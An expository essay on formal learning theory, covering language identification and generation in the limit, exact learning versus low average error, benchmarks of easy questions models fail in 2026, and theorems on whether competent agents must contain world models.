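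In 1967, E. Mark Gold proposed a game to make precise what it means to be able to speak a language (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*). An opponent picks a language K from a collection and reveals its strings one at a time. The opponent may choose any order and repeat strings, but must eventually reveal every string in K. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is, without learning whether the guess is right. The learner identifies K in the limit if, from some point on, it always guesses K. A collection is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, whatever order the opponent chooses.

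Gold proved that no learner can identify a collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. A small part of such a collection shows why: {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. The opponent repeats 1 until the learner names {1}, then alternates between 1 and 2 until the learner names {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. If the learner never names the current finite set, the opponent keeps repeating that set's numbers and the learner fails on it. If the learner names every finite set in turn, the opponent eventually shows every positive whole number, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on the infinite set.

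If the learner guesses a language that contains all of K and more, no further sample can refute the guess. This problem disappears if the opponent also reveals strings outside K and labels them as such. The learner can then guess the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far, and it eventually settles on K because every wrong candidate before K comes to conflict with a label.

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 exactly which collections can be identified without such labels. Every language L in the collection must have a tell-tale, a finite set of strings from L that no candidate that is a proper subset of L contains in full. There must also be a procedure for finding the tell-tales. After seeing L's tell-tale, a learner can name L without the risk that K is a proper subset of it. In Gold's example, {1, 2, 3} is its own tell-tale, but the infinite language has none because any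 finite set of numbers fits inside one of the finite candidates.

### Producing new strings

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) changes the goal of the game. After each revealed string, the program outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to K and has not appeared before. All the candidates must be infinite, since otherwise the program could run out of new strings. The paper proves that one algorithm succeeds on every collection, including those that no learner can identify.

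The following list, adapted from one of their examples, shows the difference:

- L₁: all whole numbers, including the negative ones
- L₂: the whole numbers from 0 up
- L₃: the whole numbers from −1 up
- L₄: the whole numbers from −2 up, and so on

Like the infinite language in Gold's example, L₁ contains all the other candidates and has no tell-tale, so the collection is not identifiable. Generation is still easy, because one more than the largest number seen so far belongs to every candidate that contains the samples. A program that outputs this number is right from the first step, without having to find out where the language starts.

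In other collections, no unseen string is certain to be valid. Suppose each candidate consists of an endless sequence with equal gaps, such as 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus any finite set of extra numbers. If the samples so far are 4, 17, 20, 30 and 40, all five could be extras. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that a program can still succeed by adding the gap between the two largest samples to the largest one, which here gives 50. This works because there are finitely many extras, so eventually the two largest samples always come from the sequence.

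A general algorithm can't depend on such tricks. Generating from the first candidate until a sample rules it out, then moving to the next, can fail. On the list above, no sample ever rules out L₁, so if K is L₃, the program may keep outputting numbers like −7 forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead look for critical languages. A candidate is critical if it contains all the samples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. At step t, the program looks at the first t candidates, finds the last critical one and outputs a new string from it. Here is a possible run when K is L₄:

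| Step | New sample | Critical languages | Output comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | L₁ | all whole numbers |
| 2 | 0 | L₁, L₂ | 0 up |
| 3 | −1 | L₁, L₃ | −1 up |
| 4 | 3 | L₁, L₃ | −1 up |
| 5 | −2 | L₁, L₄ | −2 up |

The program might output −7 at the first step, which would be invalid. All its later outputs are valid, even though it doesn't reach L₄ until step 5. At step 4, L₄ fits the samples but isn't critical, because L₃ also fits them and L₄ isn't a subset of L₃.

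The method works on any list because only finitely many candidates come before K. Each of these either contains K or lacks some string of K, which the opponent must reveal eventually. Once that has happened, every earlier candidate that still fits the samples contains K, so K is critical and remains so. Any critical language further down the list lies inside K by definition. The last critical language is therefore safe to generate from. (A program may be unable to check whether one infinite language lies inside another, so the full algorithm compares growing finite portions of them.)

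The program can't detect when it has reached this point. If K were L₁ instead of L₄, the five samples in the table could have been the same. The program would continue to output valid numbers, but if the opponent revealed lower numbers slowly enough, the program would never output one below the lowest sample so far. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth, where breadth means covering the full range of valid strings. Their algorithm gives up breadth and may generate from increasingly sparse parts of K.

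A learner can generate valid strings without identifying their source, even with only two candidate languages. Suppose one contains all strings and the other only strings of even length. However many even-length strings the learner has seen, an odd-length one may still follow, so no fixed number of samples is enough to identify the language. But a program that outputs new even-length strings always produces valid output, because both languages contain them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any finite collection of languages, a number of distinct samples that can be fixed in advance is enough for valid generation.

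Prompts can remove this advantage. Suppose both candidates contain every string that starts with "a". Of the strings that start with "b", the first candidate contains those of odd length and the second those of even length. If all the samples so far start with "a", a program without prompts can keep to strings that start with "a", but one that has to continue the prompt "b" must guess whether the length should be odd or even.

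### Random samples

Training data don't come from an opponent who picks the most confusing order. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study i.i.d. samples from a distribution that gives positive probability to every string in K and to no others. They compare two errors after n samples:

- identification error = Pr(the learner names a language other than K)
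- generation error = Pr(the program's output is not a new string from K)

Their guarantees are pointwise, like those of Bousquet and colleagues. The generation error can fall exponentially for every collection. For nontrivial collections, the identification error can fall at almost an exponential rate if the collection meets Angluin's condition. Otherwise, every learner has some distribution on which its identification error doesn't approach zero.

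This failure occurs because the learner has only finitely many samples and can't tell whether they are enough. If it knew the whole distribution, it could name the language, because the language consists of exactly the strings that are possible under that distribution. In the exercise and fitness example, two structures produced the same distribution, so even knowing the whole distribution would not have been enough to tell them apart.

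Suppose a learner names L₂ 99 percent of the time after seeing 1,000 samples from some distribution on L₂. Suppose we then change the source so that it also produces −1 once in a million draws. A thousand samples will contain −1 only about 0.1 percent of the time, so the learner will still nearly always name L₂. To succeed on the new source, it must switch to L₃ once it has enough samples. We can then add −2 with a much smaller probability, and so on. The final source can produce every integer, but at infinitely many sample sizes the learner very probably names a smaller language.

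### Valid output or complete output

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better algorithm could combine validity with breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues require the generator to be able to output every string of K that is missing from its training data, and nothing else. They prove that this is impossible for any non-identifiable collection if a program can determine which strings the generator can output. That condition holds for every generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do.

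This is because a generator with full breadth would make the collection identifiable after all. A program could label any string as inside or outside K by checking whether the generator can output it, and Gold showed that such labels are enough for identification.

On the list of whole numbers, a generator that never outputs anything below its lowest sample misses infinitely many strings if K is L₁. A generator that does output lower strings risks invalid output if K is a smaller language. Kalavasis and colleagues compare invalid output to hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible falsehoods. They compare missing output to mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture.

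Allowing the generator to miss finitely many strings doesn't help, at least if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Later work, summarised by Kalavasis and colleagues, extended the impossibility result to generators whose possible outputs no program can determine, under a variant of Angluin's condition. That work also includes an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually stops producing invalid strings but still covers a substantial part of the language.

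If a model also sees examples of invalid strings, full breadth becomes possible again for every collection. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback, which includes examples of wrong outputs. The invalid examples can also be i.i.d., so the limitation comes from seeing only valid strings, not from i.i.d. sampling.

### When the true language is not on the list

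Internet text contains typing errors, fragments and advertisements, so probably no grammar on a list of candidates produces exactly that mixture. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, therefore allow the samples to come from any distribution. Since there may be no correct candidate, they score each one by the probability that a sample falls outside it. The learner has to name a candidate whose score is close to the lowest possible.

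If some candidate achieves the lowest score, the learner's expected shortfall can fall almost exponentially, even when Angluin's condition fails. If the candidates' scores approach a lower limit that none of them reaches, the shortfall may fall arbitrarily slowly. The standard is lenient because it doesn't penalise a candidate for being too large. A learner could meet it by naming the set of all strings, if that is on the list. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju also study a stricter version that rules out a candidate if a smaller one has the same score. Their algorithm for this version requires the source to produce all the strings in a tell-tale of some best-scoring candidate.

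When K is on the list of candidates, a learner that has identified it can generate valid output by choosing unseen strings from it. Without that assumption, identifying the best candidate may not help the learner generate. Suppose the candidates are the even numbers and the odd numbers, and the source produces multiples of 4 in 99 percent of draws and the number 7 in the rest. A learner will quickly identify the even numbers as the best candidate. But if it then outputs 6, the output is invalid because the source never produces 6.

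Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju prove that with no assumption about how the source relates to the list, every generator fails on some source more than 99 percent of the time at infinitely many sample sizes. For finite collections, the error falls exponentially under the fairly weak assumption that the source can produce every string in at least one candidate. If the multiples of 4 were also on the list, a program could discard the even numbers because 2 never appears, and generate multiples of 4.

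A string counts as valid in this setting if the source can produce it, so 7 is valid even if it is a typing error. A successful generator has learned what its source might produce, which may not be correct.

### What fluent output is evidence of

These results make valid output weaker evidence that a model understands its source. The program that adds one to the largest number never makes a mistake, but it follows the same rule whichever candidate is the true one. It also gives no way to tell whether −3 is valid, which is the kind of question that separates the candidates. Someone who saw a million of its outputs might still conclude that it had learned the language.

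Language models are less free to keep to safe strings, because users choose the prompts. Sensible responses to prompts about almost anything are therefore better evidence of understanding than valid output on a model's own selection of subjects. A model that could generate every valid string and no invalid ones would provide stronger evidence still, since this amounts to identifying the language. However, no finite set of outputs can show that a model can generate every valid string.

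Training also pushes language models towards breadth, rather than the caution of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm. Under the logarithmic loss, a model has an infinite loss if it gives zero probability to a string that occurs. The definitions of Kalavasis and colleagues depend on which strings a generator can produce, not how often it produces them. Since networks usually give every token some probability, they produce invalid output by this standard unless every string is valid, even if an invalid string is extremely unlikely.

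Identification is similarly strict. As with the two comparison rules, a learner can fail completely at naming the source while making almost no errors on further samples. Suppose K is L₁ and a learner always names the set of whole numbers from its lowest sample up. It is wrong at every step. But among n + 1 i.i.d. samples, the last is lower than all the others with probability at most 1/(n + 1), so after 999 samples, the next one falls outside the named language at most one time in a thousand on average.

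The impossibility results also depend on which candidates are on the list. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, complains that cognitive scientists often blame the complexity of individual languages instead of looking at how the candidates relate to one another. A collection with only one language, like any class with only one structure, is trivially identifiable however complex the language is. An infinite collection is just as easy if no two candidates share a string, since one sample identifies the source. Gold's proof defeats every learner by using an endless chain of larger and larger languages, together with one that contains exactly their strings. No bias in the learner helps with that collection, but a source that rules out most of the chain would make the problem easy. The theorems leave open whether the possible sources of human text form such a chain, which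 is an empirical question.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue only that a model can generate valid text without exploiting statistical regularities. They accept that developers should exploit these regularities, and don't claim that language models work like their algorithm. A network that writes good English may have learned the rules of English, or it may have learned a large part of the language in which it rarely makes mistakes, and we can't tell which from its valid sentences alone.

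## Does low error on the training distribution mean the right rule was learned?

It is hard to say exactly what a fluent model has missed about English, because nobody has written down all the rules. Arithmetic and logic have exact rules, but even there a model can answer almost every question from its training distribution correctly and still have learned the wrong rule. György and colleagues see this as a basic flaw in how developers train AI systems. For deductive reasoning, they want developers to aim for exact learning, which requires a model to be right on every input.

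### Exact learning

Let θ stand for the parameters of a trained model, x for an input, y for a correct answer and ℓ for the loss. Exact learning means minimising

L*(θ) = sup_x E[ℓ((x, y), θ) | x]

The expectation is only over the randomness in the answer, so it has no effect when each input has a single correct answer. The supremum gives the model's error on its worst input.

L* is also the worst average loss over all input distributions, so a model that has learned exactly will do well however the inputs change after training, as long as the correct answer to each input stays the same.

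Suppose a bank's program should approve a withdrawal if the balance covers it, but has learned to approve only if the balance is larger than the request. Tests on random balances and requests would rarely reveal the mistake, but customers who close their accounts withdraw their full balance, and the program would refuse all of them.

If the loss counts wrong answers and every input has one right answer, L* is 0 for a model that makes no mistakes and 1 for every other model. Although L* defines success clearly, it is a poor measure of progress, because a model that fails on one input in a trillion gets the same score as one that is always wrong.

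The developers of a general-purpose system can't know which questions people will ask it. When it does badly on a benchmark, they typically add more data and retrain it. György and colleagues interpret this cycle as a sign that developers want exact learning, even though they train for low average loss.

The term comes from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s, in which the learner can ask whether a particular input belongs to the target, or propose a rule and ask for a counterexample. A learner choosing between the two comparison rules could propose "strictly larger". If that were wrong, the counterexample would have to be an equal pair, such as 5 and 5, which would show that the other rule is correct. A learner that receives only i.i.d. samples has to wait until such a pair turns up.

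### Comparing two numbers

György and colleagues start with a more obvious example than the comparison rules. One rule labels every string of d bits 0, and the other does the same except that it labels the all-zeros string 1. No learner can reliably tell these rules apart without about 2^d random samples. A developer might blame the data, since nearly every data set would contain only one of the two labels.

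This excuse doesn't apply to the comparison rules. Under "at least as large", 50.05 percent of pairs of ten-bit numbers have the label 1, and under "strictly larger", 49.95 percent do. Every pair can also occur in training, so the training distribution has no gaps.

Both rules are also simple. Each is a linear classifier, which multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and returns 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The inputs are the 20 bits of the two numbers. If the first number's bits have the weights 512, 256 and so on down to 1, and the second number's bits have the same weights with a minus sign, the total is the first number minus the second. The rule is "at least as large" if the threshold is 0 and "strictly larger" if it is 1.

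Low average error is easy to achieve. A learner that knows the true rule is one of these two needs no samples, since either rule gives the right answer for at least 99.9 percent of pairs. A learner that considers every linear classifier doesn't need many. There are fewer than 2^(d²) linear classifiers on d bits, so the standard bound for a finite class gives a number of samples that is always enough.

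Finding the rule can take far more samples than reaching low error. When each number has m bits, the two comparison rules disagree on a fraction 2^(−m) of inputs. György and colleagues' lower bound, which holds for any class of rules, then implies that for every learner with fewer than 2^(m−1) samples, there is at least one of the two rules that it fails to find with probability at least one quarter.

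| Bits in each number | Samples that are enough for an error rate below 1 percent | Samples below which finding the rule is unreliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 28,000 | 512 |
| 25 | 173,000 | 17 million |
| 50 | 690,000 | 560 trillion |

The numbers in the middle column are large enough to guarantee success 99 percent of the time, whichever linear classifier is correct and however the inputs are distributed. They are generous estimates, so in the first row the middle column is higher than the last. But the middle column grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, while the last column doubles with every extra bit.

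### Learners without a preference

The general bound shows only that every learner fails on one of the two rules, and a developer usually cares about a single rule. György and colleagues show that, for many common learners, the developer cannot count on the failure affecting the other rule.

A learner is symmetric under a transformation if transforming its data changes its answer in the same way. If A is the learner, D the data and g the transformation, then

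A(gD) = gA(D)

A learner has label symmetry if flipping all the labels in its training data flips all its predictions. It has variable symmetry if reordering the parts of every input in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. A multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, has both symmetries if we train it with gradient descent from suitable random starting weights.

Such a learner is no better at finding "at least as large" than at finding "strictly larger":

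1. Take a data set with labels from "at least as large". Swap the two numbers in every pair and flip every label. The pair (3, 7) with label 0 becomes (7, 3) with label 1, and the pair (5, 5) with label 1 becomes (5, 5) with label 0. The new labels all follow "strictly larger".
2. All pairs are equally likely, so the new data set is as probable under "strictly larger" as the old one was under "at least as large".
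3. Because the learner is symmetric, it is as likely to find "strictly larger" from the new data as "at least as large" from the old data.
4. Its probability of failure must therefore be the same under both rules.
5. With fewer than 512 samples, the general bound makes this probability at least one quarter for one of the rules, so it is at least one quarter for both.

The general version replaces the other rules in the class with transformed copies of the rule itself. Let p be the smallest fraction of inputs on which a rule disagrees with a transformed copy, ignoring transformations that leave the rule unchanged. If the transformations don't change the input distribution, a symmetric learner with fewer than 1/(2p) samples has at least a one-quarter chance of failing to find the rule.

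Transformers depend on the order of their inputs, so they don't have variable symmetry. But an untrained transformer treats all tokens alike. Swapping 0s and 1s in both numbers makes the larger number the smaller one. Swapping the bits and flipping the labels therefore also turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger", and the same bound applies.

The bound doesn't apply to a learner that always returns "at least as large", because that learner isn't symmetric. It also doesn't apply to a language model that has already learned to treat 0 and 1 differently. If someone asks the model whether 5 is at least as large as 5, the question also contains the rule, so the model doesn't have to infer it from labelled pairs. The model had to learn what "at least" means from its training data, but those data include explanations as well as examples. The theorem is therefore better evidence about networks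 that learn a rule from scratch than about how language models handle arithmetic.

### Choosing the examples

Part of the difficulty comes from sampling examples at random. A maximum-margin classifier is the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 labelled examples is enough for this classifier to get every input right. For a pair of ten-bit numbers, d is 20, so it needs at most 42 of the 1,048,576 possible pairs.

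The proof starts from the classifier that the learner would return if it saw every possible input. Its weights are a sum, with nonnegative coefficients, of differences between an example with label 1 and an example with label 0, both on the margin. Carathéodory's theorem implies that d + 1 of these differences are enough, which makes 2d + 2 examples, since each difference uses two.

For "at least as large", the examples on the margin are the equal pairs and the pairs in which the first number is smaller by one. Only about one random pair in 512 is on the margin. Even sampling at random from the margin doesn't help much. In simulations of this problem by György and colleagues, the number of samples the learner needed still grew exponentially with the number of bits. This is because very few pairs on the margin have different leading bits. For ten-bit numbers, 511 and 512 are the only such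 pair out of 2,047. Until that pair turns up, the data contain no evidence that a number with a leading 1 is larger than a number with a leading 0.

A teacher who knows the rule can include this pair. But the right examples depend on the learner as well as the rule, and György and colleagues expect that a multilayer perceptron would learn very little from the same small set. The examples don't need to form a certificate, which would rule out every other candidate, because the maximum-margin learner's inductive bias helps it choose among the candidates that remain.

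Training can even destroy a rule that a network already has. György and colleagues describe work by Guy Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's weights so that it solved a kind of logic problem perfectly. Further training on examples of the problem, with the usual next-token loss, could cause it to make mistakes. György and colleagues suggest an explanation based on linear classifiers, where gradient descent on this loss moves towards the maximum-margin classifier for the training samples. That classifier may be wrong on other inputs.

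### Learning the steps

Honghua Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a large gap between average performance and correct reasoning on logic puzzles. A puzzle contains facts ("frail"), rules ("if frail then grumpy") and a question ("grumpy?"). One way to generate puzzles is to pick the facts and rules at random and work out what follows. Another is to decide first which statements are true and then pick facts and rules that agree with them. The same procedure solves both kinds, but networks that had reached near-perfect accuracy on one kind were less accurate on the other.

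György and colleagues changed what the network had to learn by training a transformer on the first kind of puzzle with solutions that derived one new fact at a time. On test sets of 2,048 puzzles, it scored 100 percent on the first kind and 99.9 percent on the second. A single step is easier to learn than the whole chain, and it works the same way however the puzzle was generated. The result falls short of exact learning, but it weakens the case that training on samples must produce shortcuts that break on a new distribution. Today's reasoning models also write out intermediate steps.

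### Does the rule have to be exact?

One objection is that many natural tasks have no exact rule. Nobody can define which arrangements of pixels show a dog. György and colleagues accept this for image and speech recognition, where only examples define the right answer. But they require exactness for deduction, where the rules determine the correct answers once a question is specific enough. They concede that questions in ordinary language are rarely completely specific, but don't consider this a fundamental problem.

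I.i.d. training may matter even if a conventional program does all the deduction, because a model still has to translate the question into a form the program can use. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that translated mathematical statements into formal language correctly 76 percent of the time on problems like those in its training data and 46 percent on others. A proof checker can guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem matches the original question. Demanding exactness is therefore reasonable for the formal part of a task, but much less clearly so for the rest.

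Others think that rare errors may not matter, because developers might keep removing embarrassing mistakes until models are logical for all practical purposes, without aiming at exactness. György and colleagues grant that this could happen, but reply that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable if they could cause a catastrophe, and that society is giving models more and more freedom to act. Their argument is convincing for some uses but not others. An error rate of one in 1,024 is fine for sorting holiday photographs. In the bank's program, anyone who noticed the mistake could trigger it at will, so its frequency among random inputs would be a poor measure of the harm.

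### Easy questions in late 2026

In 2025, György and colleagues supported their case with a list of problems that language models had failed, including word problems about family relations, counting, simple ciphers, and calculations with one addition and one multiplication. GPT-4 had solved only 0.6 percent of a set of travel-planning problems. They acknowledged that newer models often fixed such failures, but noted that people always seemed to find similar new ones. The list is now out of date, and researchers have to search harder for easy questions that the best models get wrong.

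Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues carried out such a search in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They started with model mistakes that people had posted on social media, then wrote similar questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had to be easy for people, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

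Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group contains one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a group, a model must answer all four questions correctly in each of four attempts, without running code or searching the web.

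The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required consistency, the same five passed 85.8 percent of the groups on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 percent on a single attempt and 92.4 percent of groups. The weakest model passed 18.6 percent of groups. The exam contains only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so these scores understate how well models answer easy questions in general.

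The two scores together also show that Astra's errors are concentrated in relatively few groups. If it had the same independent 2.2 percent chance of error on every answer, it would get all 16 answers in a group right about 70 percent of the time, but it does so 92.4 percent of the time. In this way it resembles a model with the wrong comparison rule, which is reliable almost everywhere and fails in one small region. But such a model would fail on equal pairs every time, whereas the five best models, given four attempts, solved every group at least once. They seem to have the necessary abilities but not to use them reliably.

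Most of the remaining errors are visual. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual errors account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, although 58 percent of the questions (316 of 544) include an image. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31 percent, and miscounted objects another 23 percent. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason longer helped far less with visual questions than with text.

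Other recent tests show the same weakness. On the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, accuracy ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 percent, and for more than half of the questions, no model gave the right answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failed attempts at visual puzzles. It attributes 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to inferring something that the picture doesn't show directly, and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. On puzzles that at least five models failed, typically 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason, so the errors are not just random.

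This changes the evidence for György and colleagues' position, which concerned deduction and made an exception for tasks like image recognition. Most of the failures in Humanity's First Exam now fall under that exception. The mathematics is unaffected, since a high score still can't rule out a mistake on some untested input, but failures at elementary deduction support their position much less than they did in 2025.

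Such failures still occur in text. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests 21 models on school mathematics problems in several wordings. The median model solved 93.8 percent of the problems in the original wording. Of the problems a model solved in that wording, the median share it failed in at least one other wording was 18 percent. Of the problems it failed in the original wording, the median share it solved in at least one other was 64 percent. The models' median accuracy on a general-knowledge test was about 71 percent, so most of them were probably well behind the best models. Still, rewording a problem doesn't change the arithmetic, so it would not affect a model that had exactly learned to solve such problems.

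### People make mistakes too

Understanding can't require a perfect record, because people who understand arithmetic still make mistakes in it. György and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, though they point out that formal systems already achieve flawless deduction. That is a good reason to demand more of a machine than of a person when mistakes are dangerous, but it doesn't show that a system that makes mistakes lacks understanding.

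People also no longer have a clear advantage over models on tests of this kind. Faisal reports that the human raters for Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, while the five best models each scored at least 96 percent. On SimpleBench, a collection of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, nine people averaged 83.7 percent. Its developers used to state on the website that this beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9 percent, but they have crossed out that claim.

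Human mistakes aren't all slips either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people short everyday problems, such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if he faces it and then turns right. When participants later repeated problems they had got wrong, their second answers were moderately consistent with their first.

Slips and a wrong rule can produce the same error rate, but they imply different things about understanding. Someone who knows what "at least as large" means may misread a pair of numbers, but will usually correct the answer after looking again. Someone who thinks it means "strictly larger" will still get 5 and 5 wrong after looking again, even if they make fewer errors overall than the first person.

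## Does competence across many tasks require a model of the world?

Someone who thinks "at least as large" means "strictly larger" can label thousands of random pairs of numbers before anyone notices. But if she also has to find equal numbers by checking whether each is at least as large as the other, the mistake shows up at once, because she will never find any. A new task can reveal a mistake that more random examples of the old task would probably miss. This is a reason to consider the worst case over tasks. If the tasks are varied enough, perhaps only a model that has learned the structure can do well on all of them.

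The main theorems on this question are about agents, which choose actions, rather than about predictors.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea is older than modern machine learning. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which act to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. The outcome depends on the system's state and the regulator's action. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so its actions are a function of the system's states.

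The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the action whose outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it could always take just one of them and do equally well.

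Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, but the function can be constant. If shutting the window is enough to keep a room's temperature steady, an optimal regulator can shut it whatever the weather, so nobody could learn anything about the weather from the regulator. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says their paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematical paper.

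*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement that covers every good regulator. If an agent keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable set of states, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which change as new input arrives. But these beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent, and they may be trivial, as they would be for the regulator that shuts the window. Keeping one quantity steady is so easy that success at it doesn't guarantee anything more.

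### Goals with several steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) get a stronger conclusion by requiring the agent to be competent at many goals. Their environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P that doesn't depend on earlier events. The agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

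For example, suppose an agent can push a walker left or right along a line of five positions. The ground is slippery, so a push to the right from position 3 moves the walker to position 4 with probability P and otherwise leaves it where it is.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, such as reaching position 5 and then returning to position 1. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each is to work. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

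A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every goal and every history. The theorem assumes that the policy is deterministic and that, for every goal of depth up to n,

Pr(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability that any policy could reach)

δ measures regret relative to the best policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45 percent of the time. The requirement is worst-case over tasks because the same δ has to hold for every goal.

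Richens and colleagues prove that such a policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n is 51 and about 0.053 when n is 201. Even if an agent is guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the error is at most about 0.053 if its goals are long enough (n = 1,801).

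The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and n is 201, the error can be slightly larger than P itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard while treating some rare transitions as impossible.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof contains a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose the walker starts at position 1, and we want to know the probability that a push to the right from position 3 succeeds. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

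- Push left first, and then have at most k of the next 25 rightward pushes from position 3 succeed.
- Push right first, and then have more than k of them succeed.

After the first push, the agent can't influence the count. It just has to keep bringing the walker back to position 3 and pushing right, which it can always do because there is no time limit. Its first push is therefore a bet on how many of the 25 attempts will succeed. This goal has a depth of 51 because each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first push adds one.

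If P is 0.6, the chances of winning are as follows:

| k | At most k succeed | More than k succeed | Better first push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 0.27 | 0.73 | right |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.59 | right |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.42 | left |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.27 | left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left when k reaches 15. Someone who doesn't know P can raise k from 0 until the agent switches, then divide k by 25 to get 0.6. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, but only where the two options are about equally good. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to work as the better one. So it must switch at 14, 15 or 16, and the estimate is between 0.56 and 0.64.

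Repeating this for every position, push and next position produces the whole table of transition probabilities. The walker has 50 probabilities, and testing 26 values of k for each takes 1,300 questions, though a binary search would need far fewer. The procedure uses only the agent's answers, without access to the environment or the agent's internal workings. For the theorem to apply, the agent only has to be good at the goals in these questions, not at every goal of depth n.

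### Experiments with agents that break the assumption

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler procedure, which offers the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success, P, is 0.6, six successes in a row (0.047) are less likely than three failures (0.064) but more likely than four (0.026). If the agent chooses three failures over six successes, but six successes over four failures, we can infer that P⁶ is roughly (1 − P)^3.5, which gives an estimate of 0.59 for P.

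Their environment had 20 states and five actions, and each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of data. The mean error of the extracted probabilities fell with more data and, up to a point, with deeper goals:

| Steps of training data | Error at depth 10 | Error at depth 50 | Error at depth 600 |
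| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every depth and with every amount of data, the agents failed completely at some achievable goals. Their worst-case δ was therefore 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked because their average regret was low, which suggests that the worst-case assumption is stronger than necessary.

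An error of 0.031 is hard to judge because it is unclear which transitions were averaged. Richens and colleagues describe it as an average over all combinations of state, action and next state. The 20 probabilities for each action in each state add up to 1, so estimating every probability as 0 would give an average error of only 0.05. If the average instead covers only transitions that can occur, the same estimate would have an error of at least 0.2, and 0.031 looks much better.

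The bigger limitation is that each agent was built to estimate the transition probabilities from its data and plan with them. The experiment therefore confirms that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices when we already know the agent has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model ends up with one, which is the more interesting case for the debate about understanding.

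### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes without its policy revealing any transition probability. Suppose the walker is at position 3 and the goal is to be at position 4 after the next step. As long as pushing left is worse, the agent should push right whether this works 90 percent of the time or 10 percent.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for every immediate goal, whatever the probabilities are, so an optimal agent's choices are consistent with any value of P from 0 to 1.

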